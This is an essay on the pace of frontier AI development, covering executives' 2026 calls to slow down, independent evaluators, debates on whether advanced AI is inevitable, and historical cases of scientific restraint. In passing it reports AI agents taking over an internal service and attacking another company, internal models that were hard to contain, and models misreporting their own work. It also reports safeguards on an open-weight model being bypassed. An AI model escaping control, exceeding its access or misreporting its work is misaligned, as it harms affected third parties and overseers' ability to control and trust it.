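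Some people thought the letter was too weak. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, objected to its opening line that a better future "is not guaranteed". He wrote that if engineers disagreed as much about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it immediately. Mowshowitz thought the vagueness was a reasonable compromise to get so many signatures.

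On September 11, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman had raised the idea of a voluntary pause with rival companies at a staff meeting that month. The next day, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models."

He gave two reasons. AI's growing ability to build its successors had drastically sped up progress since about the summer, and the Hugging Face break-in had persuaded him that a similar but more capable group of agents could do catastrophic damage, perhaps taking over much of the internet within six to twelve months. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He argued that by 2026 even an extra year or two could greatly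 reduce the risk.

His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of employees, so they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, including ways to verify it.

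Anthropic committed only to the first step, which does not slow anything down. Evaluators can check whether a company stays within a limit, but there was no limit yet.

Altman and Musk backed the call the same day, according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026). DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis had already publicly supported having the ability to slow down, as Google researcher Stephanie Chan pointed out in a comment on the July letter.

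If all of them meant it, the race may be closer to a coordination game than to the prisoner's dilemma that Axios described, because each would rather slow down with the others than win by racing. Geoffrey Irving argued in August that it was not a prisoner's dilemma, and that one company stopping would make it easier for others to stop. He thought the situation was already so dangerous that nobody at a frontier company should be doing capabilities research. But public support for a joint slowdown is weak evidence of sincerity, because an executive who would secretly take advantage of a rival's restraint also has reason to recommend it.

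### Objections to pacing

One objection to pacing is that it would protect the companies already in front. Large companies can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than new ones can, and a limit on capabilities would make it harder for anyone to overtake the leaders. Amodei says people have accused Anthropic of seeking such "regulatory capture". Critics can point to his essay, which recommends coordinated pacing partly because developers would not have to sacrifice their commercial advantage. But it would be much harder to get the leaders to sign an agreement that took away their lead, and a policy that benefits its supporters can still reduce the risk.

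Another objection is that China would catch up. Axios reported that American companies and officials feared losing their lead to Chinese developers, whose open-weight models were closing the gap. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* partly answers this objection by arguing that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker American models to learn from or steal.

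The group nevertheless treats China as a limit on how much the United States can reduce the risk alone. In the worked example that supplied Gan's 75% risk of catastrophe, strict American regulation could cut the risk to around 40% while keeping the country ahead of China. Given these rough guesses, people who accept the objection still have reason to favour domestic rules, but those rules alone would leave an enormous risk.

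The evaluators may also lack independence. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) highlights Amodei's admission that although Anthropic's safety reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Evaluators working inside the company could find what it leaves out, but they would depend on the company for access, and it might be able to influence what they publish.

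There was also financial pressure against a slowdown. Axios estimated that roughly 40% of the US stock market's value was tied to expectations about AI. In *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, Cheng (2026) called the agreement between rival companies a rare moment but noted that other forces were still pushing for acceleration.

### What had changed by December

President Trump's administration had already been restricting individual models over the summer, with few published rules. AI executives were due to meet the president in Washington on 29 September, the day after OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). By November the White House had set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and issued an accord on superintelligence. Amodei says the accord recommended industry-wide steps similar to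 his own. Trump's response went some way towards the first and third parts of Amodei's plan, but in November Amodei was still asking for a law limiting how fast companies could go.

Anthropic and OpenAI brought in independent evaluators fairly quickly. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access like that of employees, and compared them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

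Supporters of the race to the top can cite this sequence, since Anthropic committed first and OpenAI, its main rival, did something similar two months later. But the White House was recommending the same kind of step, and OpenAI had its own reasons to reassure people after July. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which of these mattered most. Whatever the reason, the evaluators could make a later agreement easier to keep, as Fudenberg and Koh's analysis suggests.

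In November, two months after Amodei's call to slow down, Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, and Google finished a series of four Gemini 4 releases. The executives may still have been sincere. Amodei had warned that progress would still seem fast, and the releases might have come sooner without the new safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, says that the company's stricter requirements are slowing releases. But the companies had not agreed on how to measure pace, so outsiders could not check whether any of them had slowed down.

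As a partial solution, OpenAI has since proposed that developers agree on a series of capability thresholds and show that their safeguards work before passing each one, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). OpenAI suggests tracking progress partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and has decided to publish how its own scores changed over time. It says its pause in training and evaluation hurt its competitive position. The proposal doesn't specify where the first threshold would be or what a company would have to do to pass it.

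Amodei's second essay proposes five elements of legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and wider pacing of the frontier. He says Anthropic has taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily. He still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes people can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. That promise is much vaguer than the one the company dropped in February, which at least tied a pause to the company's own published procedures.

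### Alarm inside the companies and criticism outside

On 24 November Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies reportedly had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

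OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and rightly added that keeping a model inside the company does not make the model safe. A company that uses a powerful model privately for its research can still lose control of it, as OpenAI did in July, and private use may also speed up development of the next model.

The report relies on insiders' accounts, and frightened insiders may be more willing than their colleagues to speak to a journalist. But if the report is right, senior people at both companies probably know about the danger, which makes it harder to call a later disaster an unforeseeable accident.

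Six days earlier the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had organised a public statement that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". The signatories accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cited its February decision to drop the commitment to pause. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI development to go faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

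Amodei's second essay, published the same month, gives the fullest version of Anthropic's defence. He argues that the size of the risk depends on how companies build AI, so a careful company at the frontier can make the whole field safer than it would be without that company. He admits to many mistakes, but says Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times outside pressure forces it to act in ways that are hard to see.

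The two sides are partly arguing about different standards. Anthropic could be more careful than its rivals and still be unsafe. Its defence is mostly about its effect on other companies, while the statement is about the danger of what the company is building.

### Motives and missing cases

Outsiders can only infer why a company held back, and the cases of restraint also have commercial explanations. A model that misreports its own work is dangerous, but it is also a bad product. OpenAI was also short of computing power in September, when demand for Astra led it to stop accepting new customers for its $200 subscription, as Siddiqui reported. A company that cannot serve its existing customers loses less by delaying another model. Companies could also have held back because they feared regulation or lawsuits, rather than out of concern for humanity.

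It is also uncertain why companies yielded. Anthropic may have dropped its commitment to pause because its leaders sincerely believed a careful company should stay at the frontier, or because they wanted to win and found an acceptable way to justify it. Readers can't tell which from the published policy, because it would read the same in either case.

But competition alone doesn't easily explain why OpenAI's conduct changed within a few months. In early July it resumed security tests two days after finding that agents had taken over an internal service. Its agents then attacked another company, and hundreds of OpenAI staff signed a public letter. In late September it gave up a planned launch because of test results, although its rivals were still racing. OpenAI may have come under pressure stronger than that from its rivals, in which case the decision was still not entirely free. But that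 pressure came largely from people who chose to speak up, investigate or regulate, so competition between companies did not determine the outcome.

Most of these delays lasted weeks or a few months, and the longest lasted about a year. No company is known to have lost its place among the leaders because of one. The record is good evidence that people inside and outside a company can influence when it releases a model and with what safeguards. It is much weaker evidence that a frontier developer would accept falling permanently behind, and Anthropic's revised policy suggests that at least one would not.

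The record is also incomplete, because the companies wrote much of it. They announce some of the models they withhold, but have little reason to publicise a launch their own testers objected to. They may also have abandoned dangerous models without telling anyone, so the record could make them look either better or worse than they were. Reports from the embedded evaluators could fill some of these gaps, particularly if they cover models that the companies never release.

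## Is advanced AI inevitable, or could developers hold back?

AI companies have shown that they can delay a model for weeks or months, but many people in the industry think that far more powerful AI will be built whatever anyone decides. "Technology happens because it is possible," Altman told the New York Times in 2019, echoing the physicist Robert Oppenheimer.

People who call advanced AI inevitable often conflate the claim that it will exist eventually with the claim that someone is bound to build it soon, so a developer may as well build it now. There is much better evidence for the first claim.

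### The case for inevitability

The most general argument for inevitability comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose writings on it include *The Future of Humanity* (2009). EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* summarises it as the hypothesis that people will eventually obtain every technological capability the laws of physics allow, as long as they keep doing science and developing technology. Given enough time and inventors, somebody will try every route that works, though the conjecture doesn't include a timeline.

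Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) go much further in *The future of AI is already written*. They founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy. They compare civilisation to a stream running into a valley, where barriers can delay the water but not stop it from reaching the valley floor. Their main evidence is that people often invent the same thing independently at about the same time. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France each discovered the modern method of smelting aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. AI seems to fit the pattern, since enough computing power for a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020 and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

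Barnett and colleagues also list bans that failed. Catholic monarchies could not contain the printing press. Britain outlawed the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States classified strong encryption as a munition, then gave up within five years as the software spread over the internet. They accept that governments have restrained nuclear power and human cloning. But nuclear power had good substitutes, such as coal and gas, and cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage. They consider nuclear weapons a better test because nothing could substitute for them, and many countries built them.

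Allan Dafoe, who co-wrote the structural account of AI risk, proposed a mechanism in 2015 that could explain such a pattern. He argued that military and economic competition selects which technologies survive. A society can refuse a powerful technology, but it then tends to lose ground to societies that adopt it, until it copies them or falls under their control. People can therefore have real choices within a company or a decade even if competition determines the outcome over centuries. Japan's rulers, for example, restricted guns and most foreign contact for more than two hundred years, while no foreign rival seriously threatened them. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japan rapidly armed and industrialised.

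Competition can also produce a result that every competitor dislikes. In the 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines a thousand fish farms on one lake. If they all run a $300-a-month filter, each makes $700 a month in profit. A farmer who switches the filter off makes $999, because that farm's pollution costs each farm only $1. The others have the same reason to switch theirs off, and if they all do, the pollution wipes out everyone's profit. Alexander fears that competition will eventually eliminate everything people value that does not help them compete.

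These arguments make a serious case that advanced AI is inevitable. AI promises gains in almost every kind of work and in war, and a developer that holds back risks losing to one that does not. But Alexander lists coordination as one of the things that can restrain this kind of competition. The farmers, for instance, could agree on a rule and fine anyone who broke it. Their example shows why restraint needs enforcement, but not whether AI developers could arrange it.

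### "Eventually" and "now"

*On Inevitability* (2026), an essay on superintelligence, compares arguing that it will be built eventually, so why not now, with arguing that you will die someday, so why not today. Almost anything will happen if people wait long enough, so a claim of inevitability is useful only if it specifies a number of years.

If advanced AI will exist eventually, that is a reason to prepare for it, but it doesn't give any particular company a reason to build it this year. A company that uses inevitability to justify going ahead must also assume that someone else would build the same thing at about the same time, and that the world would be no worse off if the company got there first. Bostrom's conjecture doesn't support either assumption.

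Simultaneous invention gives some support to the premise about timing. If Hall had abandoned his work on aluminium in 1886, Héroult would still have found the process. But nobody was trying to stop either of them. The example shows that one inventor stopping may change little when everyone else carries on. That is a different case from the leading inventors and their governments agreeing to stop.

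Barnett and colleagues accept that people can delay a technology. Their advice to speed up automation therefore depends on the separate claim that its benefits, such as great wealth and much longer lives, will far outweigh its harms. Someone who agreed that automation was inevitable but expected it to go badly should want to delay it. *Water Above the Ocean* takes roughly this position. It defends a form of technological determinism but presents this as grounds for concern, because governments that no longer depend on their citizens' labour may not treat them well.

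People may also be able to change the order in which technologies arrive, as Luke Drago, co-founder of the company Workshop Labs, argues in *Technocalvinism*, a reply to Mechanize. Bostrom has also recommended slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* gives the example of household refrigerators, which run on electric motors instead of burning gas because the electric power industry influenced consumers, not because electricity was bound to win. People would probably have had refrigerators either way, so the stream metaphor holds for the broad outcome but not for the details. With AI, such details could matter enormously, since a few years' difference in when autonomous systems arrive could determine whether anyone knows how to control them.

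Kulveit, who co-wrote the bleak account of gradual disempowerment, raises a deeper objection. Humanity isn't very good at coordinating now, but it could improve, and a civilisation able to act on its intentions could choose which technologies to develop. This is more a hope than a forecast. Still, the failures of sixteenth-century censors don't settle whether governments would fail today, when they have satellites and only a few chip suppliers to inspect.

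### Could people choose not to build it?

The physicist Anthony Aguirre calls superhuman AI "far from inevitable". In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he points out that societies have already limited nuclear technology, space weapons and the bioengineering of humans. The journalist Garrison Lovely similarly argues that powerful forces drive technology but that people can shape those forces and have done so before.

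These precedents show different degrees of success. Nobody prevented nuclear weapons from existing, and nine countries now have them. But in 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Sweden, Switzerland and Indonesia considered building a bomb but never did. Nuclear weapons, which Barnett and colleagues treat as the best test, therefore support both sides. Some states built a weapon that gave them an overwhelming advantage, but treaties, alliances and pressure then kept most others from following.

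AI may be easier to restrict than many of the technologies on the Mechanize list. Anyone could copy encryption software for almost nothing, whereas the leading AI companies spend enormous sums to move the frontier slightly. *On Inevitability* counts only two companies at the frontier. That leaves out Google, but even a more generous count would be short. Aguirre wants governments to measure and cap the computing power that developers use, which is feasible because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips. The plan's weakness is that better algorithms can do more with the same chips. Even so, the limits might hold for years, which would be enough to refute the claim that someone must build the technology now.

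Aguirre would keep powerful "Tool AI" but prohibit systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. Barnett and colleagues think such tools will lose out to full automation, because a tool needs a human worker, while a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms without one. Much of the dispute is about whether tools can provide most of the benefits. If they can, forgoing AGI would be like forgoing nuclear power, which countries have managed to do. If autonomous systems are far more useful, it would be harder, more like forgoing nuclear weapons.

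### Why the evidence does not settle it

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, studied a related dispute over whether AGI will transform society at all. They conclude that the dispute rests more on views of history than on technical knowledge. The two sides differ on whether intelligence can be non-biological, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether progress will speed up, hold steady or stall.

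The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis have argued for years over much the same data. Kurzweil sees exponential growth, while Modis sees the middle of an S-curve, which rises steeply and then flattens. The two are hard to tell apart until the flattening starts. Neither method has a good record. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve that showed internet use levelling off at about 72%, but the US figure has since passed 90%. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams used the growth of coal production to predict that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025.

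Surveys of experts do not solve the problem. In a survey that Bostrom helped run and used as evidence, only 31% of those invited replied, and about 68% of respondents came from conferences run by the pollsters. People who already take AGI seriously are more likely to attend these conferences and to answer questions about AGI.

Fisher and Severini also argue that believing AGI is inevitable can help make it so. If companies and states think AGI is certain to arrive, each has a strong reason to build it first. OpenAI's origins are an example. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They announced OpenAI that December, adding a competitor to the race.

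### Are people in a race, or just racing?

Katja Grace, who has surveyed hundreds of AI researchers, argues that companies and countries may be hurrying to build AI even though hurrying doesn't serve their interests. In Time in 2023, she compared AI development to a crowd crossing thin ice toward riches on the far shore. Everyone could reach the riches by walking carefully, but one person decides to sprint because Bob might sprint first and would be clumsier. If the ice breaks, everyone drowns, including the person who sprinted.

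Although Alexander wrote the fish-farm story, he also doubts that AI is a race in the usual sense. *Most Technologies Aren't Races* compares AI to electricity, cars and computers, which made some inventors and companies rich but barely changed the balance of power between countries. Every developed country now has all three. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or did not. A country two years behind in AI has somewhat worse AI, unless AI becomes able to improve itself almost overnight. In that case being first would matter a great deal, but nobody would have time to correct the system as it changed. Alexander concludes that nobody needs to win the race if AI is an ordinary technology, and that if AI is extraordinary enough to make winning vital, alignment is vital too.

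The AI race also has no obvious finish line, as the law professors Arbel and Tokson point out in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026). Knowledge leaks so fast that a leader's advances may help its rivals progress too. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024 without explaining how it worked, but the release showed competitors that the approach could succeed. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek had a model of the same kind. Arbel and Tokson concede that leads have lasted for decades in stealth aircraft and advanced chip-making machines, where know-how is harder to copy. They doubt that self-improving AI would give anyone a permanent lead, because returns usually diminish and electricity and hardware would limit progress. If that forecast is wrong, the case for racing looks much stronger.

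*Against racing to AGI*, by the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), addresses the national-interest argument for racing. Supporters of this argument believe the first state to control AGI would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate every other state. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing increases several dangers, and that solving alignment would remove only one of them. A country with well-aligned AGI could still face misuse, a preventive war by a frightened rival, a chain of social breakdowns or a gradual transfer of power to AI. This advantage is also less certain than it seems, because a rival could steal the model or sabotage the data centres before the lead became decisive.

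Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument depends heavily on whether one country's restraint affects its rival. In one of their payoff tables, a country gets 3 if neither side races, 3 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if only its rival does. Racing is therefore never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races. But if the rival is certain to race when the country does, racing yields 1, while holding back yields, on average, 3 times the chance that the rival also holds back. Restraint is then better if that chance is above one third. They say that only the order of the payoffs matters, so the exact threshold means little. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race regardless, because they think this is never the case.

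In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) wrote in October that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and note that the United States has allowed some sales of advanced chips to China. They trace the story of a race mainly to American officials and companies, some of which benefit from it. This is reasonable evidence about public policy, but a secret programme would leave few public signs. They stress the danger that China will start racing because American leaders keep announcing a race, as President Trump did when he wrote, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

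Most of these arguments concern countries, and companies may have different incentives. Grace notes that whether Meta beats Microsoft may matter little to most people but a great deal to the two companies' investors and researchers. Companies could therefore have reason to race even if their countries would gain little from it.

### Do incentives explain the behaviour of developers?

Yudkowsky and Soares think incentives explain less than developers say. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, a companion to their book on superintelligence, concedes that there is "a grain of truth" in the explanation by incentives. An engineer who thinks that resigning would barely change the risk can stay, earn a fortune and enjoy the status. Musk, who once called AI far more dangerous than nuclear weapons, said in 2025 that it was happening with or without him and that "you can either be a spectator or a participant."

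But Yudkowsky and Soares put more weight on ordinary human failings. One is that people in AI have become used to risks that would horrify other engineers. They say that bridge designers generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years. Amodei has put the chance of AI going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10 to 25%, which is at least 10,000 times higher. They also blame optimism about untested plans, and suspect that some executives who talk about extinction do not really imagine it happening.

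A medical example supports the point about habit. For more than two decades, anaesthetists accepted between 1 and 10 deaths per 10,000 operations, a rate that seemed low compared with the other risks of surgery. In the 1980s they adopted simple monitoring standards, and the death rate fell about a hundredfold. Competition had not forced them to tolerate the deaths. But the example makes reform look easier than it is for AI developers, because a hospital that monitors its patients properly does not lose its market to a rival by doing so.

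Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that fear of China is a later excuse, since OpenAI's founders did not give it as their reason in 2015. That seems right about China, though Altman's email shows that fear of a rival was there from the start. They admit that most of their account is guesswork about other people's minds.

They also observe that people who expected superintelligence to kill everyone did not start AI companies, so the field came to be led by people who had convinced themselves that it would be fine. If so, the leaders' optimism is partly a result of who enters the competition. Replacing today's executives with more cautious people might achieve little if investors then funded new optimists.

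### Three attempts to hold back

Scientists have tried to hold back dangerous research before. Three attempts, in 1939, 1974 and 2024, had very different results.

In January 1939 physicists learned that German chemists had split the uranium atom. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, saw that a bomb might be possible if each split released enough neutrons to split more atoms. On 2 February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris to suggest that physicists might keep fission results from Nazi Germany. Joliot's team reported in *Nature* on 18 March that fission releases neutrons. Szilard persuaded a reluctant Enrico Fermi to delay publication, and colleagues in Britain were willing to help. But Joliot refused in early April, partly because related American findings had already reached the press. On 22 April *Nature* published his team's estimate of about 3.5 neutrons per fission. The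 estimate was too high, but it suggested that a chain reaction was possible. Two days later the chemists Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth told the German military that uranium might yield an explosive of unprecedented power, and that the first country to use it would have an unsurpassable advantage.

American physicists did stop publishing sensitive results from 1940, when fewer people had to agree and the war had made the reason obvious. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that work on fission had vanished from American journals, and he correctly warned Stalin that the United States was probably building a bomb. The American physicists kept these secrets because they were trying to get the bomb before Germany did, so even their success was not an example of giving up a technology.

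The second attempt at restraint was more successful. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses might escape and spread cancer. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with safety rules that were stricter for experiments judged more dangerous. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued binding guidelines for the research it funded.

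No one is known to have broken the pause, but the later rules were not always followed. In 1977 it emerged that a team in San Francisco, competing with others to clone the insulin gene, had used a piece of DNA before regulators had certified it. Regulators relaxed the rules from the late 1970s as the feared harm did not appear. In 1982 the United States approved human insulin made by bacteria, so the scientists at Asilomar had only delayed the benefits of their research.

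The third attempt concerns mirror life. Many biological molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but living things use mainly one form of each. A bacterium built from the opposite forms might escape immune systems and predators, and so spread unchecked through people, animals and plants. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should create one without strong evidence that it would be safe, and asked funders not to support attempts. Some of them had worked towards mirror cells themselves, including the biologist Kate Adamala, who stopped that work.

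Scientists met in Paris in June 2025 to discuss the danger of mirror bacteria, and later debated which research to restrict. Many want to keep making individual mirror molecules, which could become long-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. No laboratory is known to have made a mirror bacterium, but this is weak evidence of restraint because the scientists thought it would take at least a decade anyway.

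| | Fission results, 1939 | Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Mirror life, 2024 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected gain | Scientific credit, then possibly a decisive weapon | Discoveries and medicines, still available after a delay | Small, since separate mirror molecules offer most of the benefits | Huge profits, scientific progress and possibly military power |
| Number of actors | A few teams, in countries close to war | Many laboratories, but few public funders | A few research groups | A few leading developers, mostly in two rival countries, with many followers |
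| Ease of checking | Poor, because the experiments were small | Fair, through grants and publications | Fair now, but harder as the tools spread | Good for huge data centres, poor for algorithms and private use of models |
| Clarity of the danger | Clear to a few physicists before they had the key measurement | Uncertain, and later evidence was reassuring | A clear mechanism that nobody can safely test | Real incidents, but strong disagreement about the chance of catastrophe |

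The expected gain seems to explain these outcomes better than the number of actors. Szilard needed only a few teams to agree, but one refused and the plan failed. Berg had to persuade far more laboratories, but asked them to pause for only a few months. Like the physicists, AI developers stand to gain a lot and fear a hostile rival. But their work is easier to check, because tens of thousands of chips are hard to hide. That makes an Asilomar-style pause, or the coordinated pacing some executives now propose, more plausible than permanent abstention. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, though, and technologies that people quietly abandoned are easy to overlook.

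Restraint is also harder in AI because the technology is already commercial. Berg and his colleagues asked for their pause about two years before the founding of Genentech, the first major company built on recombinant DNA, and no business depends on mirror bacteria. AI developers already have customers and investors, as well as enormous data centres to pay for, so restraint would cost them far more than it would have ten years ago.

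How governments understand the danger could matter even more. A country has little reason to make a mirror bacterium, which would threaten it as much as its enemies. Countries built atomic bombs for their destructive power, which mainly threatened the other side. Superintelligence could resemble either. Governments have reason to build it, as they did the bomb, if they expect to control it, and to avoid it, like mirror life, if they expect to lose control.

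## Does it matter if one researcher or company refuses?

When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, he told the New York Times that part of him regretted his life's work. He consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have."

The excuse combines a factual claim, that the outcome would have been much the same without Hinton, with a moral claim, that this made it acceptable for him to do the work. The moral claim doesn't follow from the factual one, since a getaway driver is guilty even if the gang had another driver waiting.

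### Would somebody else have done it?

Other researchers would probably have done some of Hinton's best-known work if he hadn't. In 1986 he, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a method for working out how to change each weight in a neural network to reduce the network's errors. Paul Werbos had described the method in 1974, and Yann LeCun and David Parker had each developed a version of it around 1985.

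For a century, sociologists have collected cases in which scientists independently made the same discovery. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 in 1922. Robert Merton, who studied 264 such cases, argued in 1961 that this is the normal pattern in science. He thought that even a genius could be replaced, though it might take several other scientists.

Long lists of simultaneous discoveries are weaker evidence than they seem. In 1963 the historian Derek de Solla Price imagined a thousand blindfolded people each reaching at random for one of a thousand apples. On average, 368 apples would have one hand on them, 184 would have two and 61 would have three. Merton's list has similar proportions, with 179 discoveries made twice and 51 made three times. But in Price's example, 58% of the apples that anyone reaches have only one hand on them. So even when there are many simultaneous discoveries,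 most discoveries could still have had only one discoverer at the time. Without that person, someone else could still have made the discovery later, so one person's absence usually delays a discovery.

The lists could also understate how replaceable scientists are, because people often abandon a project when a rival publishes first.

The deaths of leading scientists provide a more direct test. In 2019, Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin examined what happened to research fields after 452 eminent life scientists died. The scientists' collaborators published less in the field, but outsiders published more, and the outsiders' papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Research in these fields continued after the loss of a leading figure, though the work was different.

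### How far behind are the followers?

The time followers take to match the leading AI companies gives a rough idea of how long a company's withdrawal would delay progress. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes an open-weight model's score on a combined index of tests and finds the first day a publicly available proprietary model reached it. Epoch AI makes similar comparisons with its own index. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (UK AI Security Institute) cover only cyber skills, such as finding and exploiting security holes.

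| Comparison | Source | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight model (Kimi K3.1 Pro, Chinese), 3 December 2026 | Raschka | 93 days |
| Best American open-weight model (Amazon Ergo), 3 December 2026 | Raschka | 177 days |
| Best open-weight models, average from January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months |
| Chinese models behind American ones, average since 2023 | Epoch AI | 7 months, ranging from 4 to 14 |
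| Best open-weight model on cyber skills, October 2026 | Barry | 6–7 months |
| Leading open-weight models on cyber skills, 2026 | AISI | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 in most of 2025 |

These figures are approximate. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the gap grew to 93 days because no better open-weight model appeared in the next 29 days. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against comparing models from different years on a single set of tests, because every test reflects the period in which it was made. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the true lag could be longer.

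If every leading closed developer stopped and open-weight developers worked independently of them, the open-weight developers would reach the same point after roughly the length of their lag, about three to seven months. But followers learn from leaders, so the delay could be longer. DeepSeek built its reasoning model after OpenAI had shown that the approach worked. Followers can also train their models on a stronger model's answers (distillation) and raise money by pointing to the leader's success. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as Minimax and Zhipu AI, two of its Chinese competitors, did together. A company with so much less computing power would probably find it hard to stay only a few months behind without borrowing ideas.

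Suppose a follower is four months behind the leading company and keeps up by copying it, but would progress at half the leader's speed on its own. The leader stops today, a year before it would have reached a dangerous capability. The follower needs four months to catch up with the leader's last model, then 24 months to cover the remaining distance alone. The capability arrives after 28 months instead of 12, a delay of 16 months, or four times the measured lag.

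For a single company, the open-weight lag can mislead in the other direction. Anthropic's nearest followers are OpenAI and Google, which released new models within weeks of it in November. If Anthropic stopped, they might match it almost at once, particularly if they hired its staff and rented its chips. They might also slow down because they had one less rival to fear, as the competitors do in Gan's model. Nobody has measured how a leading developer's withdrawal would affect the others, because none has withdrawn.

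One company's refusal can matter even if it delays a dangerous release by only a few months. When Anthropic held back Claude Mythos in April 2026, it gave access only to selected defenders. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that these defenders found more than 10,000 security holes in critical software. About five months later, attackers could download GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model that can also build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. GLM-5.3 was released less carefully than Mythos, but defenders had already used the months in between. This is Anthropic's own account of a decision that reflects well on it, and Anthropic had also built the first such model.

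### Harm that nobody causes alone

Even if the factual claim were entirely true, the moral claim would need its own argument. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the moral claim in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975). In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people each have a bowl of a hundred beans for lunch. Each bandit takes one villager's lunch. Later the bandits begin to doubt that this is right, so on their next raid each takes a single bean from every bowl. Each bandit can now claim that he harmed nobody, because no villager would notice one missing bean, but the villagers still lose their whole lunch.

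Glover answers that small harms add up even when nobody can perceive them. If it takes a hundred such acts to cause a noticeable harm, each act causes a hundredth of it. Each bandit took a hundred beans, so he is responsible for the equivalent of one lunch, as he was on the first raid. Similar reasoning applies to the million managers in the earlier example, who each add a tiny chance of losing control to AI.

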